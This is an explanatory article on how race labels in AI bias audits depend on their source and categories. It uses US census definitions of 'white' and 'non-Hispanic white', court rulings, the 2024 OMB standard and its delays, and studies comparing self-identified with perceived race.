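# Self-identified and perceived race in AI bias audits: what the census categories "white" and "non-Hispanic white" show about label error

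## What a race label in a bias audit records

An AI bias audit tests whether an AI system's errors, decisions or outputs differ between groups of people. The auditor runs the system on a set of people, sorts them into groups, and compares a rate across the groups, such as how often the system made a mistake or turned down a loan. Auditors call the difference between two groups' rates a disparity. Many audits sort people by race, so someone has to decide which race to record for each person before the rates can be calculated.

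Face matching gives a simple example. British police search custody photographs for the face of an unknown suspect, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is an audit of the software behind those searches in the Police National Database. The testers had photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,914 searches the database held no picture of the person, so any result above the software's similarity threshold was a false match. With the threshold at 0.8, false matches turned up in 0.04% of searches for white people and 5.5% of searches for Black people:

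disparity = P(false match | labelled Black) − P(false match | labelled white) = 5.5% − 0.04% ≈ 5.5 percentage points

That number depends a good deal on the threshold and on how people are grouped. The software made no false matches at a threshold of 0.9, so this disparity disappeared. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so 5.5% describes neither group well. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same 401 people to test a system that scans passers-by on the street. The difference between the groups' false alert rates was statistically significant at a threshold of 50 but not at 55.

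Engineers expect thresholds to matter and report them, but the word "labelled" in the formula gets less attention. In both audits the label was self-defined ethnicity, which each person chose from a list of police codes. If a panel of strangers had labelled the same faces, the software would have made the same mistakes, but some could have been counted under a different group, which could have changed the disparity.

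Sometimes the source of a race label is unknown. In the field's best-known dispute, ProPublica journalists compared how COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, treated Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) asked how the sheriff's office had decided each defendant's race. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told them he did not know. Police forces may ask the person, copy a state record or judge by appearance, and practice varies from place to place.

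### Asking, looking, guessing and computing

The sociologist Roth argued in *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016) that "race" refers to several variables that correlate but often conflict, and that the choice between them can change how much inequality a study finds. *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, reproduces her example of Salvador, a restaurant worker in New York who gives his race as Puerto Rican. He has dark skin and Indigenous features, and some Americans see him as Black. He thinks Americans see him as Hispanic because of his accent and name. On the census he ticks White, because no box fits and in Puerto Rico he could think of himself as closer to white than to Black. A dataset with one race column would hold only one of these four labels.

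Self-identified race is the category a person chooses for themselves, and it depends on whether they write an answer freely or pick from a list. For example, Salvador writes "Puerto Rican" but ticks "White". Hanna and colleagues, who adapt Roth's scheme for AI research, match free answers to studies of voting and social networks, and ticked boxes to population and disease statistics.

Observed race is the category another person assigns to someone based on appearance, name, speech or other cues. The cues available depend on the amount of contact. A stranger with only a photograph can see skin, hair and features, while an employer who has held an interview also knows the person's accent and surname. Hanna and colleagues therefore pair judgements from appearance with racial profiling and discrimination in public places, and judgements after interaction with discrimination at work and in housing.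 An annotator label, which a paid worker or an AI model attaches to an image in a dataset, is a form of observed race, nearly always based on appearance alone.

Reflected race is the category a person believes others usually assign to them. Interviewers typically ask, "How do other people usually classify you in this country?" The person may be wrong about how others see them. White, Lawrence and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-assigned race and health*, reviewed 18 studies of "socially assigned race" and found that most used this question, while others used an interviewer's own classification of the respondent, so the term covers both reflected and observed race. Researchers collect either measure because a police officer, doctor or hiring manager who discriminates usually acts on the race they perceive, and may never learn which category the person would have chosen.

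Inferred race is the category that a calculation or lookup rule gives as likely for a person's surname, address or birthplace, without anyone asking the person or looking at them. Health researchers have used lists of distinctive surnames to identify South Asian and Chinese patients, but Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, consider this method hard to extend to most other groups. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the US standards institute's large audit of face recognition, the testers had race labels only for their mugshots. For the other photographs they had country of birth, which they considered a reasonable proxy for race in the 24 countries they chose.

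Real variables can mix these methods. The 1979 National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a long-running US study, has a default race variable that is hard to interpret for this reason. In *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026) traced it to an interviewer's observation, the father's race, the ethnicity and home language of people in the household, and whether the family name was on a Census Bureau list of Spanish surnames. Interviewers were told to code Filipino descent as Hispanic. Everyone left over went into "non-Black, non-Hispanic", which many researchers then renamed "White".

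Skin tone, hair texture and other physical features are separate from both self-identified and perceived race, and an auditor can measure them without assigning anyone to a racial category.

### Two invented people

Two hypothetical people, Rima Haddad and Tomás Valdés, illustrate the differences. Rima is a Lebanese American, born in Ohio, with olive skin and dark curly hair. Tomás is a Cuban American with light skin and brown hair, who came to Florida as a child and still has a slight accent.

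US forms have long defined a white person as one with origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa, and a Hispanic person as one of Cuban, Mexican or other Spanish culture or origin, "regardless of race". The Kentucky Council on Postsecondary Education's *Table 2* repeats this wording for colleges. Under these definitions, both of them can correctly tick White, and Tomás also ticks Hispanic.

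| Measure | Rima | Tomás |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified, in her or his own words | Lebanese | Cuban |
| Self-identified, on the long-standing US form | White, not Hispanic | White, Hispanic |
| Observed, by strangers with a photograph | Some choose Middle Eastern, some white, some Hispanic | White |
| Observed, after a conversation | Middle Eastern, once she gives her name | Hispanic |
| Reflected | Middle Eastern | Hispanic |
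| Inferred from surname | White, if the method has no Middle Eastern category | Hispanic |
| Inferred from a description of origin | White | White |

The last row follows a rule from the SEER Program (2007), which runs cancer registries in the US. SEER gave its coders a list for converting nationality and ethnic descriptions into race categories, and the list puts both "Arab" and "Cuban (unless specified as Black)" under White.

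Suppose an auditor tests a face-matching system and uses people whose form answers classify them as non-Hispanic white as the comparison group. Rima and Tomás both filled in the form correctly, and the group includes Rima but not Tomás. Yet strangers shown their photographs would call Tomás white without hesitating, and often decide that Rima is something other than white.

### Wrong source, wrong categories

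Whether the auditor has made a mistake depends on the property under test, meaning the attribute that would lead to the suspected harm. That could be skin tone, the race a landlord perceives, or membership in a legally protected group. A label can fail to match this property in two ways.

One kind of label error is source mismatch, in which the label comes from the wrong person for the question being asked. Roth (2010), in *Racial Mismatch*, interviewed 60 Dominican and Puerto Rican migrants in the New York area. They described discrimination based on how they looked, but the race they reported was a poor guide to their appearance, partly because they understood the census question in different ways. Anyone who uses their census answers to look for that discrimination will tend to miss it. The reverse mistake is to rely on a stranger's opinion of people's photographs when testing whether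 a service works for people who identify as Black.

The other is category mismatch, in which the label's definition groups people differently from the property under test, no matter who assigns the label. In 2016 the Illinois State Police told local police to stop using the code H, for Hispanic, and to enter W, for white, for a person of Hispanic ethnicity. Minnesota's instructions for people filling in their own fingerprint cards list Cuban, Puerto Rican, and Central or South American under White. An audit of how a system treats Hispanic people would fail with either set of records, because W covers both Tomás and a Norwegian American.

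So replacing the source of the labels does not fix their categories, or vice versa. For example, an audit might test whether a program that scores video interviews gives lower scores to people who look Middle Eastern. Its labels would need to record how each person looks to others, with Middle Eastern and white as separate categories.

| | Middle Eastern is its own category | Middle Eastern people count as white |
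|---|---|---|
| **Strangers label the videos** | No mismatch. Strangers who see Rima as Middle Eastern can record it. | Category mismatch only. The same strangers have to put her somewhere else, probably under white. |
| **Applicants label themselves** | Source mismatch only. Rima ticks Middle Eastern, and so does a cousin whom everyone takes for Irish. | Both. Rima and her cousin tick White, and the group the audit is about has no label. |

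The top right cell is common in research on faces. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) describes a set of categories that has become close to standard in image datasets for fairness work: East Asian, South Asian, white and Black. Annotators pick one by looking at a face. The paper points out that it is unclear where the hundreds of millions of people in the Middle East and North Africa should go. Hiring more annotators, or more careful ones, would not solve this, because the set has no category for them.

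### When "label noise" is the right term

Machine-learning researchers call errors in recorded labels "label noise". The usual model assumes each case has a true value and gives the probability that a case with true value i is recorded as j, P(recorded = j | true = i). Given estimates of those probabilities, a statistician can often work out how far a result is off. The formula is meaningful only if there is a true value that the label was supposed to record.

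Large files of race labels usually contain some noise. A clerk may type the code for Black when a person ticked White, or an annotator may click the wrong button. Noise also arises if the auditor wants the category most strangers would choose for a face but asks a single stranger who sees it differently. In the mugshots that NIST used, 60.2% of the photographs were labeled W and 33.3% were labeled B, while 3.2% had no label and about 0.1% had one of 17 undocumented codes. Some of those codes are presumably typing errors. When a police force has a rule like the one in Illinois, a W for a Hispanic man reflects a problem with the rule rather than noise, because the officer recorded what the rule required.

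When self-identified and observed race disagree, the two labels may both be right. If Tomás says he is Hispanic and an annotator says he is white, Tomás is reporting his identity and the annotator an impression. British police practice allows for this difference. Under College of Policing guidance, an officer who searches someone must note the ethnicity the person gives and, if it differs, the ethnicity the officer perceived. The police do not later try to determine which entry was wrong.

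Williams-Baron and Saperstein set out a reasonable opposing view. All these measures may be proxies for a person's position in a racially unequal society, each with its own amount of error. If so, it is fair to call the differences between them noise, and the task is to find the most accurate measure. Williams-Baron and Saperstein compared 29 ways of coding race in the youth survey against five outcomes, including wages, depression and school discipline, for men and women separately. No measure came out best in every comparison, and the survey's default variable never came out best. This is some evidence against the view, since the most accurate measure of a single thing should have come out best more consistently. It isn't conclusive, because the measures also differed in how finely they divided people. They leave the question open, and think that answering it would take several measures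 of race, each repeated at three or more points in time.

Treating self-report as the true value by default doesn't solve the problem either. Lu and colleagues prefer self-report for health research, and for many purposes they are surely right, but they add that also recording an observer's view can help expose discrimination. They also cite a US survey in which 12% of adolescents gave one race at home and another at school, and both answers may have been correct.

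An auditor doesn't need to answer the general question, only to name the property the audit tests. Each person then has a value for that property, and the auditor can count the wrong labels. If the property is how strangers classify a person from a photograph, the correct label for Tomás is "white" and his own answer of "Hispanic" is an error. If the audit instead tests how an interviewer sees him after half an hour of conversation, "Hispanic" is correct and the photograph label is wrong.

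## How the US census defines white and non-Hispanic white

Most race labels in US data use or adapt the categories in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, first issued in 1977. Agencies needed comparable figures to enforce new civil rights laws. The directive now covers the census, federal surveys, and paperwork such as mortgage applications and school registration. Many employers and universities collect the same categories because they have to report in them.

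OMB has revised the list twice. Most existing data follow the first revision, OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997), which defines a white person as someone descended from the original inhabitants of Europe, North Africa or the Middle East. The definition does not depend on skin colour or on how other people perceive the person. OMB described the list as a social and political construct with no scientific basis.

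During the 1990s review, OMB received requests for a separate Arab or Middle Eastern category, which would help in monitoring discrimination. It rejected them because public comments showed no agreement on who belonged in the category, and a 1996 trial of a question combining race, Hispanic origin and ancestry did not settle this. It asked for more research. Middle Eastern people therefore stayed under White largely because there was no agreed alternative, so the decision is poor evidence that they saw themselves as white or that others did.

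The second revision, by OMB (2024), moved groups such as Lebanese, Iranian and Egyptian from White to a new category, Middle Eastern or North African (MENA). White now covers only the original peoples of Europe, with English, German, Irish, Italian, Polish and Scottish as examples. Nearly all the public comments on the change supported it, though a few objected that some people from the MENA region consider themselves white. Such people can still tick White, or both boxes.

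OMB had better evidence this time, mainly a 2015 Census Bureau test with a sample of 1.2 million homes, and it used the test to decide which groups to list as examples. Several commenters wanted the MENA category to name Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but OMB left them out because most people in the test who identified with those groups had not chosen the MENA box. Some agencies have adopted the 2024 list, but the census and its largest companion survey have not.

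### Two questions, several kinds of white

When people report for themselves, the 1997 standard requires two questions wherever feasible. The first is whether the person is Hispanic or Latino. The second is the person's race, with five boxes: White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. People can tick more than one, and the census adds a box for Some Other Race. The race question has no Hispanic box because Hispanic origin counts as an ethnicity.

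Statisticians then combine the answers. "White alone" means everyone who reported White and no other race, Hispanic or not. "White alone or in combination" adds the people who reported White along with another race. The category in most news stories about the white population is narrower than either:

non-Hispanic white alone = (White is the only race reported) AND (the answer to the Hispanic question is no)

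Many Hispanics find no answer that fits them on the census race question. In the 2020 census, according to OMB, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic either gave no race or were classified as Some Other Race alone.

The 1997 standard has a different rule for observers. A clerk who records race by looking at people may use a single list that includes Hispanic or Latino, and needs to tick only one category. If a clerk ticks only Hispanic for Tomás, the light-skinned Cuban American from the earlier example, and Tomás reports himself as White and Hispanic, both records follow the standard. A dataset that pools both kinds of record will label people like him "white" in some rows but not in others.

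The last two censuses produced these counts:

| | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| White alone | 223.6 million (72.4% of the population) | 204.3 million (61.6%) |
| White alone or in combination | 231.0 million (74.8%) | 235.4 million (71.0%) |
| Non-Hispanic white alone | 196.8 million (63.7%) | 191.7 million (57.8%) |
| Hispanics who reported white alone | 26.7 million (53.0% of Hispanics) | 12.6 million (20.3% of Hispanics) |

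Between 2010 and 2020, the number of people counted as "white alone" fell by 19 million, but the number counted as white alone or in combination with another race grew by 4 million. Hispanics account for nearly three quarters of the drop in "white alone". More than half of Hispanics were in that group in 2010, compared with a fifth in 2020.

Much of this change came from the form and how the Bureau processed it. In 2010 the White box had no write-in line. The 2020 form added one for origins, with German, Irish, Lebanese and Egyptian among the printed examples. The Bureau also read up to 200 characters of each answer, up from 30, and gave each answer up to six codes, up from two. Coders classified Latin American origins written under race as Some Other Race. So if Tomás ticked White in both years and added "Cuban" on the line in 2020, the Bureau counted him as white alone in 2010 and as a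 person of two races in 2020, even if he saw his race the same way both times.

The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million to 33.8 million over the same decade. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to better question design, coding and processing, and the rest to demographic change. The changes in method probably account for a very large share. The Bureau made similar changes in 2020 to the American Community Survey, its big annual survey, and the figure for white alone fell from about 72% in 2019 to about 61% in 2021, which is too large a drop for demographic change to explain in two years.

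The non-Hispanic white count changed much less, because the coding rule mostly affected Hispanics. This is a practical reason for auditors to use non-Hispanic white as a comparison group, since "white alone" covers a different mix of people depending on whether the records follow the 2010 or the 2020 procedure.

### Is "non-Hispanic white" the everyday category?

"White" and "non-Hispanic white" are equally official categories. Both come from the same pair of questions, and the Census Bureau computes the second from the first by removing everyone who answered yes to the Hispanic question. "Non-Hispanic white" may be closer to what Americans mean when they call somebody white, since many people talk about whites and Latinos as two separate groups, and on a form with the 1997 questions only the non-Hispanic count keeps them separate.

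Neither category measures how a stranger, such as a landlord or a police officer, would perceive a person's race. Until 1960 the census more or less did measure perception, because census takers usually decided a person's race themselves, under instructions that changed from one census to the next. In 1930 they had a separate racial category for Mexicans. In 1940, after protests, the Bureau told them to record Mexicans as white unless they were definitely Indian or of another nonwhite race. Today the answers come from the household. One member often fills in the form for everyone, which OMB calls proxy reporting and distinguishes from self-report, but that member knows the others well.

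Removing Hispanics from the white category excludes Tomás but keeps Rima, the Lebanese American from the same example, whose classification as white is also disputed. Because the exclusion is based on reported origin, it can match appearance only as far as origin and appearance correlate.

About 3.5 million people reported a Middle Eastern or North African origin in the 2020 census, mostly by writing it in. If all of them were in the non-Hispanic white group, they would make up less than 2% of it. The true share could be higher, because the 3.5 million doesn't include people who ticked White and left the write-in line blank. The non-Hispanic white group excludes the 12.6 million Hispanics who reported white alone, a number equal to about 7% of the group. The census doesn't measure how many of them other people see as white.

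Because MENA people are a small percentage of the national population, counting them as white probably can't change the white group's average much in an audit with a national sample. The proportions can be very different in a local sample. In Dearborn, Michigan, more than half the residents reported MENA origins in 2020, so an auditor there who used "non-Hispanic white" as the comparison group would largely be comparing other people with Arab Americans. In Hialeah, Florida, where more than nine in ten residents are Hispanic, the same category would leave out most of the people who tick White. An audit that tests the treatment of MENA people has a problem even with a national sample, because its baseline category would include the whole group it is trying to study.

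### White in the courts

The census definition of "white" is a statistical rule, so calling "white" the legal category is a mistake. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the categories, said in 1997 and again in 2024 that nobody should use them to determine who is eligible for a federal programme. Courts have decided who is white for their own reasons, and their answers match neither version of OMB's directive.

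For most of US history, the definition of "white" helped decide who could become a citizen. A 1790 law limited naturalization to free white persons, and although Congress later admitted other groups, it did not remove race from the rules until 1952. In *Ozawa v. United States* (1922), the Supreme Court rejected a Japanese applicant on the ground that "white" meant Caucasian. Three months later, in *United States v. Thind* (1923), Bhagat Singh Thind, a Sikh born in Punjab who had served in the US Army, pointed out that anthropologists of the day classed people from northern India as Caucasian. The Court answered that judges should read "white persons" as the ordinary American understood the words, and that the ordinary American did not regard Thind as white.

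In 1923 the legal category "white" was supposed to have its everyday meaning. The Supreme Court justices had no survey of how ordinary Americans used the word, so they relied on their own sense of it. Lower courts did the same and reached inconsistent results for Arab applicants, much as annotators can disagree when labelling the same dataset. In 1942 a federal judge in Michigan refused to naturalize Ahmed Hassan, who came from Yemen, citing his dark skin and the distance between Muslim and Christian European culture. In 1944 a federal judge in Massachusetts approved the naturalization of Mohamed Mohriez, who was born in Arabia, partly on the ground that Arabs had helped carry Greek learning into Europe.

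The issue in civil rights cases was instead whether someone who counted as white could claim protection. In *Hernandez v. Texas* (1954), a Mexican American defendant objected that the county had not had a juror with a Mexican or Latin American surname in 25 years. Texas replied that Mexican Americans were white and that white people had sat on the juries. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that whether Mexican Americans formed a separate class was a question of fact about how the community treated them. The evidence included a courthouse toilet marked "Colored Men" and "Hombres Aquí".

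*Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987) concerned the boundary between white and Middle Eastern or North African (MENA). Majid Al-Khazraji, a US citizen born in Iraq, sued a Pennsylvania college that had denied him tenure. He relied on a statute descended from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. The college argued that Arabs are Caucasian and that the statute did not let one Caucasian sue another for racial discrimination. The Court looked at what "race" meant to the legislators of the 1860s. Dictionaries and encyclopedias of the time used the word for lines of descent and listed Arabs, Germans and Swedes among the races. The Court ruled unanimously that the statute protects people from intentional discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, whether or not they have a distinctive appearance. The ruling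 allowed Al-Khazraji's claim to proceed, but he still had to prove that the college had acted against him for being an Arab.

If a lender turned Rima down for being Arab, it could not defend itself under that statute by showing that her form lists her as white. But the lender's figures follow the 1997 categories and would record her as a rejected white applicant, so an auditor working from them would miss a harm that the law recognises.

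### The 2024 standard and its delays

The 2024 standard would fix part of this problem for new data. It replaces the two questions with a single one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", which has seven boxes, including Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, and White. People can tick more than one box, but one is enough. Agencies must also collect detail within each category, such as Lebanese or Cuban, unless they get an exemption.

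Rima and Tomás would move as follows, assuming that Tomás wrote "Cuban" under White in 2020 and that each would choose only one box on the new form:

| | Rima | Tomás |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 census | White alone, not Hispanic | White alone, Hispanic |
| 2020 census | White alone, not Hispanic | White and Some Other Race, Hispanic |
| 2024 standard | Middle Eastern or North African | Hispanic or Latino |

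Under the new question, someone who ticks only White will usually be a person of European descent who doesn't identify as Hispanic. "White alone" would then cover roughly the same group as "non-Hispanic white" has, minus most Middle Eastern and North African people. But two audits could both report results for "white" people and refer to different groups, depending on which standard their data followed.

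Research on how people answer the question supports the change. Census Bureau (2024) found that a MENA box helps people report that identity accurately, and that without one they tend to report it under White. The 2015 test also found that the combined question greatly reduced the number of Hispanics who chose Some Other Race. The most serious objection came from Afro-Latinos, who feared that people would tick only Hispanic and not be counted as Black. The evidence for this is mixed. The test found no significant difference between the formats in the number of Afro-Latinos, but in later interviews, about half of the participants who had ticked both Hispanic and Black at recruitment ticked only Hispanic on the combined question. OMB adopted the question and made research on how Afro-Latinos answer it a priority.

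None of this research tested whether the new categories match how strangers see people, which OMB wasn't trying to find out. Most commenters who discussed observed race wanted OMB to prohibit or limit collecting it, but some replied that an observer's label measures something different and can be the right one for studying discrimination based on perceived race. OMB kept self-report as the rule wherever possible and allowed observers to report race otherwise. It also required federal statistical surveys to record which method they used and make that information available. Auditors would benefit greatly if other datasets did the same, because the source of a label is often missing.

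The standard took effect for new federal forms in March 2024, and existing forms had until March 2029 to comply. The Trump administration has since delayed the change. OMB moved the final deadline to 28 September 2029 without explanation, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*. A White House official said in 2025 that the administration was reconsidering the standard itself. OMB also extended the deadline for agencies to publish their plans for the change from September 2025 to March 2026, and then to March 2027.

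In December 2025 the Census Bureau still proposed to use the new question in the American Community Survey from 2027, and it stood by that plan in April 2026. But in a supplement dated 11 May, it wrote that it "will use the 1997 standards in the American Community Survey". Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reported the reversal, which the Bureau had not announced. That month's Federal Register notice inviting comments on the survey did not mention the race question, as The Census Project's *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026) pointed out.

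The Bureau cited OMB's latest extension as its reason. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee behind the 2024 standard, told Talking Points Memo that the Bureau had been ready and that the decision looked political. Conservative groups had publicly opposed the standard. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the current OMB director, Russell Vought, called it "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race" and argued that finer categories generate more grievances. This objection to government racial classification in general also applies to the 1997 list and doesn't bear on which of the two questions gets more accurate answers.

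### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), that would remove race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census. The rule would also exclude noncitizens without green cards from the count used to divide House seats among the states. Every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form.

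The Bureau's main argument is that the Constitution gives the census only one purpose, to apportion House seats, and that the process "should be colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics". It also says that a shorter form might persuade more people to respond, and that government records could supply some of the information instead. According to *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* (Schneider, 2026), the notice also presents the questions as a risk to respondents' privacy.

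The constitutional reason is the strongest of these, but it covers only the apportionment of seats, for which a head count is enough. Critics reply that the country has long used the census for much else, including drawing electoral districts and enforcing the Voting Rights Act. Robert Santos, a former director of the Bureau, and Don Graves, a former deputy commerce secretary, make the voting rights argument in *New U.S. census rule could damage electoral democracy* (2026). The Latino legal organisation MALDEF (2026) told the Bureau that it relies on census data to bring and win voting rights cases, and that the rule as a whole would make Latinos less visible. Businesses object too. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) warns of large costs for market research and the industries that depend on it.

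The practical reasons, response rates and privacy, are less convincing. The Bureau is also considering a question about legal status for the same form. A concern for response rates would seem to count against adding that question, since the Bureau's own research shows that a citizenship question is likely to make the count less accurate. On privacy, Schneider notes that the administration had that summer banned the privacy protections the Bureau adopted for the 2020 results.

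If the census dropped the questions, the American Community Survey would still collect race data in the 1997 format, but only from a sample of households, so it couldn't replace a full count for small areas. Contreras reports that the Bureau could use government records for the rest and already combines records to assign race in some of its work, but that it has not explained how it would produce detailed counts from records or whether they would replace people's own answers. Civil rights advocates object that the government would then be deciding people's race for them.

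This would change the source of the labels as well as reduce their detail. Census answers come from the person or their household, while the race in an administrative record may be entered by a clerk or set by a rule like the one in Illinois that had police enter W for Hispanic people. The surname tables that some auditors use to infer race also come from census answers, and they would go out of date without new answers in 2030.

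The Bureau gave the public until 13 October to comment, then extended the deadline to 2 November. By then it had received 149,928 comments, according to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026). An outside analysis cited by Contreras found that 86% of the first 52,424 published comments opposed the rule, though commenters are not a representative sample of the public. Congress divided largely by party. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) lists 153 House Democrats against the rule and 45 House Republicans in favour.

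The rule is still a proposal, and court challenges are likely if the Bureau adopts it. The Bureau must tell Congress which topics the 2030 census will cover by 1 April 2027, and the exact questions by 1 April 2028. A new president will take office in January 2029, more than a year before the count, and could reverse the decision.

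## How often others classify people differently from how they identify

Americans usually classify others as white or Black when those people identify that way themselves. Classification and identity match much less often for Hispanic people, and many of the mismatches involve people who identify as Hispanic but whom others see as white.

Some of the clearest figures come from a 2004 health survey, in which interviewers phoned adults in seven states and the District of Columbia and asked how other people usually classified them. *Using "Socially Assigned Race" to Probe White Advantages in Health Status* (Jones, Truman and colleagues, 2008) compares the answers of 34,775 respondents with their self-identified race and ethnicity. Anyone who answered yes to the Hispanic question counted as Hispanic, so the study's "white" respondents are non-Hispanic white alone.

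Of these white respondents, 98.4% said that others usually classed them as white. Among Black respondents, 96.3% said that others saw them as Black, and 77.0% of Asians said that others saw them as Asian. Only 63.0% of Hispanics said that others saw them as Hispanic, while 26.8% said that others saw them as white. Among American Indians, just 35.9% said that others saw them as American Indian, and 47.6% said that others saw them as white.

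These figures measure reflected race. No observer classified the respondents, so 26.8% is not the share of Hispanics whom a stranger would call white. The survey would count Tomás, the Cuban American from the earlier example, as a match, although strangers who saw only his photograph would call him white.

### One group's quarter is another group's 1.5%

The same table gives two very different percentages for Hispanics whom others see as white, depending on which group is the denominator:

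P(others say white | identifies as Hispanic) = 26.8%

P(identifies as Hispanic | others say white) = 404 / 27,034 ≈ 1.5%

The first figure uses survey weights and the second uses raw counts, but this makes little difference, since the first is 26.4% without weights. The two figures differ because non-Hispanic whites far outnumbered Hispanics in the sample, so a quarter of the smaller group makes up only a tiny part of the larger one.

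If an auditor replaced self-identified race labels with reflected race, the white group in this sample would barely change, because 96% of the people in it also identify as non-Hispanic white. The Hispanic group would lose more than a third of its members, most of them to the white group. The error rate for white people would probably be about the same with either label, but the rate for Hispanics could change a lot.

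The 1.5% also applies only to places with few Hispanics. If the same 26.8% applied in a population that was half Hispanic and half non-Hispanic white, Hispanics would make up about 21% of the people whom others class as white. In a city like Hialeah, where nine in ten residents are Hispanic, they would make up about 70% if everyone else were non-Hispanic white. Auditors therefore can't apply the 1.5% from a national study to their own city.

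### Whether reflected race predicts anything

The mismatch matters partly because reflected race can capture differences that self-identified race misses. Jones and colleagues tested this with a question about general health. Among Hispanics who said others saw them as white, 53.7% reported excellent or very good health, compared with 39.8% of Hispanics who said others saw them as Hispanic. The figure was 58.6% for whites whom others also saw as white.

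After adjustment for age, education and interview language, the gap between the two groups of Hispanics was 8.7 percentage points (p = 0.04). The remaining gap between Hispanics whom others saw as white and non-Hispanic whites was 2.1 points and not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that being seen as white is associated with a health advantage, regardless of how people identify, and attribute the role of race in health to how a racist society treats people.

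The pattern is suggestive, and it also appeared among American Indians and people of more than one race. The explanation for it is less certain. Adjusting for three characteristics removed more than a third of the original 13.9-point gap between the Hispanic groups, and adjusting for others, such as income or years in the country, might remove more. The finding that Hispanics whom others see as white are as healthy as other whites is also based on only about 400 people. The margin of error on that group's 53.7% figure is roughly seven points each way, so the study could easily miss a real difference of several points.

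*Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* (Zajdel, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) used interviews from 2016 in which 23,010 people in US state and federal prisons said how they thought others would describe their race. Prisoners who thought others saw them as Latino had about 22% fewer chronic conditions and less psychological distress than those who thought others saw them as white. In Jones's survey, by contrast, the people whom others saw as white were healthier.

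Prison may explain the reversal. White Americans are less likely to go to prison than Latinos, so those who do may be less healthy than white people in general. The two studies also made different comparisons, since Jones compared Hispanics with other Hispanics. Both studies still linked health to how others classify people, which matters for choosing a label. When Zajdel and colleagues put both measures into the same model, reflected Latino identity still predicted health, but self-identified Latino identity no longer did. In the wider literature, White and colleagues found that most studies link being seen as a member of a disadvantaged group to poorer health, but some find no link.

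"Other people" could mean anyone from a cousin to a passing driver, so some researchers ask about "street race". *Influence of Stress, Gender, and Minority Status on Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, the protocol for a study of heart disease in Hispanics, defines this as the race people think others assign them based on their appearance. White and colleagues note that a 2015 survey asked 1,197 Latinos both the street race question and the usual one. Tomás could reasonably answer Hispanic to the usual question and white to the street race question. The second answer is closer to what a camera records or a passing police officer sees, though it is still his guess about how others would classify him.

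Street race can also differ within a census category. *Disaggregating the data*, a study of Asian Americans' experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic, adapted the measure by asking people which groups others mistook them for. The study then grouped people who were Chinese with those mistaken for Chinese. A Korean American in that group might face hostility aimed at Chinese people, which the label "Asian" alone would not show.

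### When an observer fills in the record

Studies with real observers usually compare an old record filled in by an official with an answer from the person or the family. The largest patient study covers the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Its clerks and clinicians recorded race by observation until 2003, when it began asking patients. Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, matched the old and new entries for nearly a million patients.

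The two entries agreed for 95% of patients, which Sohn and colleagues call excellent. But white and Black patients made up most of the sample, and the staff had matched the self-reports of 97.6% of white patients and 94.0% of Black patients. Among Hispanic patients who gave their race as white, the staff had chosen the old list's "Hispanic White" category for 83.0% and plain white for 12.4%. They had matched the self-reports of only 35.3% of Asians and Pacific Islanders and 31.8% of American Indians, and had entered about half of each group as white.

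The staff had entered 4,883 Hispanic white patients as white, but they had also made the opposite error, entering 7,472 patients as Hispanic white who later reported being white and did not report being Hispanic. Some of those 7,472 may be Hispanics who skipped the ethnicity question, since about 12% of the matched patients had no ethnicity on file. The errors partly cancel in the totals. The old records contained 42,714 Hispanic white patients and the new ones 39,330, so the totals are fairly close even though thousands of patients appear in only one of them.

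Death investigators in New Mexico were more likely to fail to record Hispanic people as Hispanic than to record others as Hispanic. *Error and bias in race and ethnicity descriptions in medical examiner records* (Appel, Edgar and colleagues, 2023) compared the investigators' entries for 1,811 people who had died with what their next of kin said by phone. Investigators had entered Hispanic for 74.4% of the people whose family described them as Hispanic and for 1.95% of the others. Nearly half of New Mexicans are Hispanic and many of the investigators knew their counties well, so inexperience probably does not explain the errors.

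The form is a more likely explanation. Investigators ticked a box to mark someone as Hispanic, and an unticked box meant "not Hispanic". The entry was therefore the same whether an investigator forgot the box or looked at the body and decided that the person wasn't Hispanic. Appel and colleagues suggest that investigators treat white as the default when in doubt. That may well be true, but their data can't distinguish such a habit from the database's own default. The comparison also depends on the family's view, and the researchers obtained interviews for only about a fifth of the deaths they tried to follow up.

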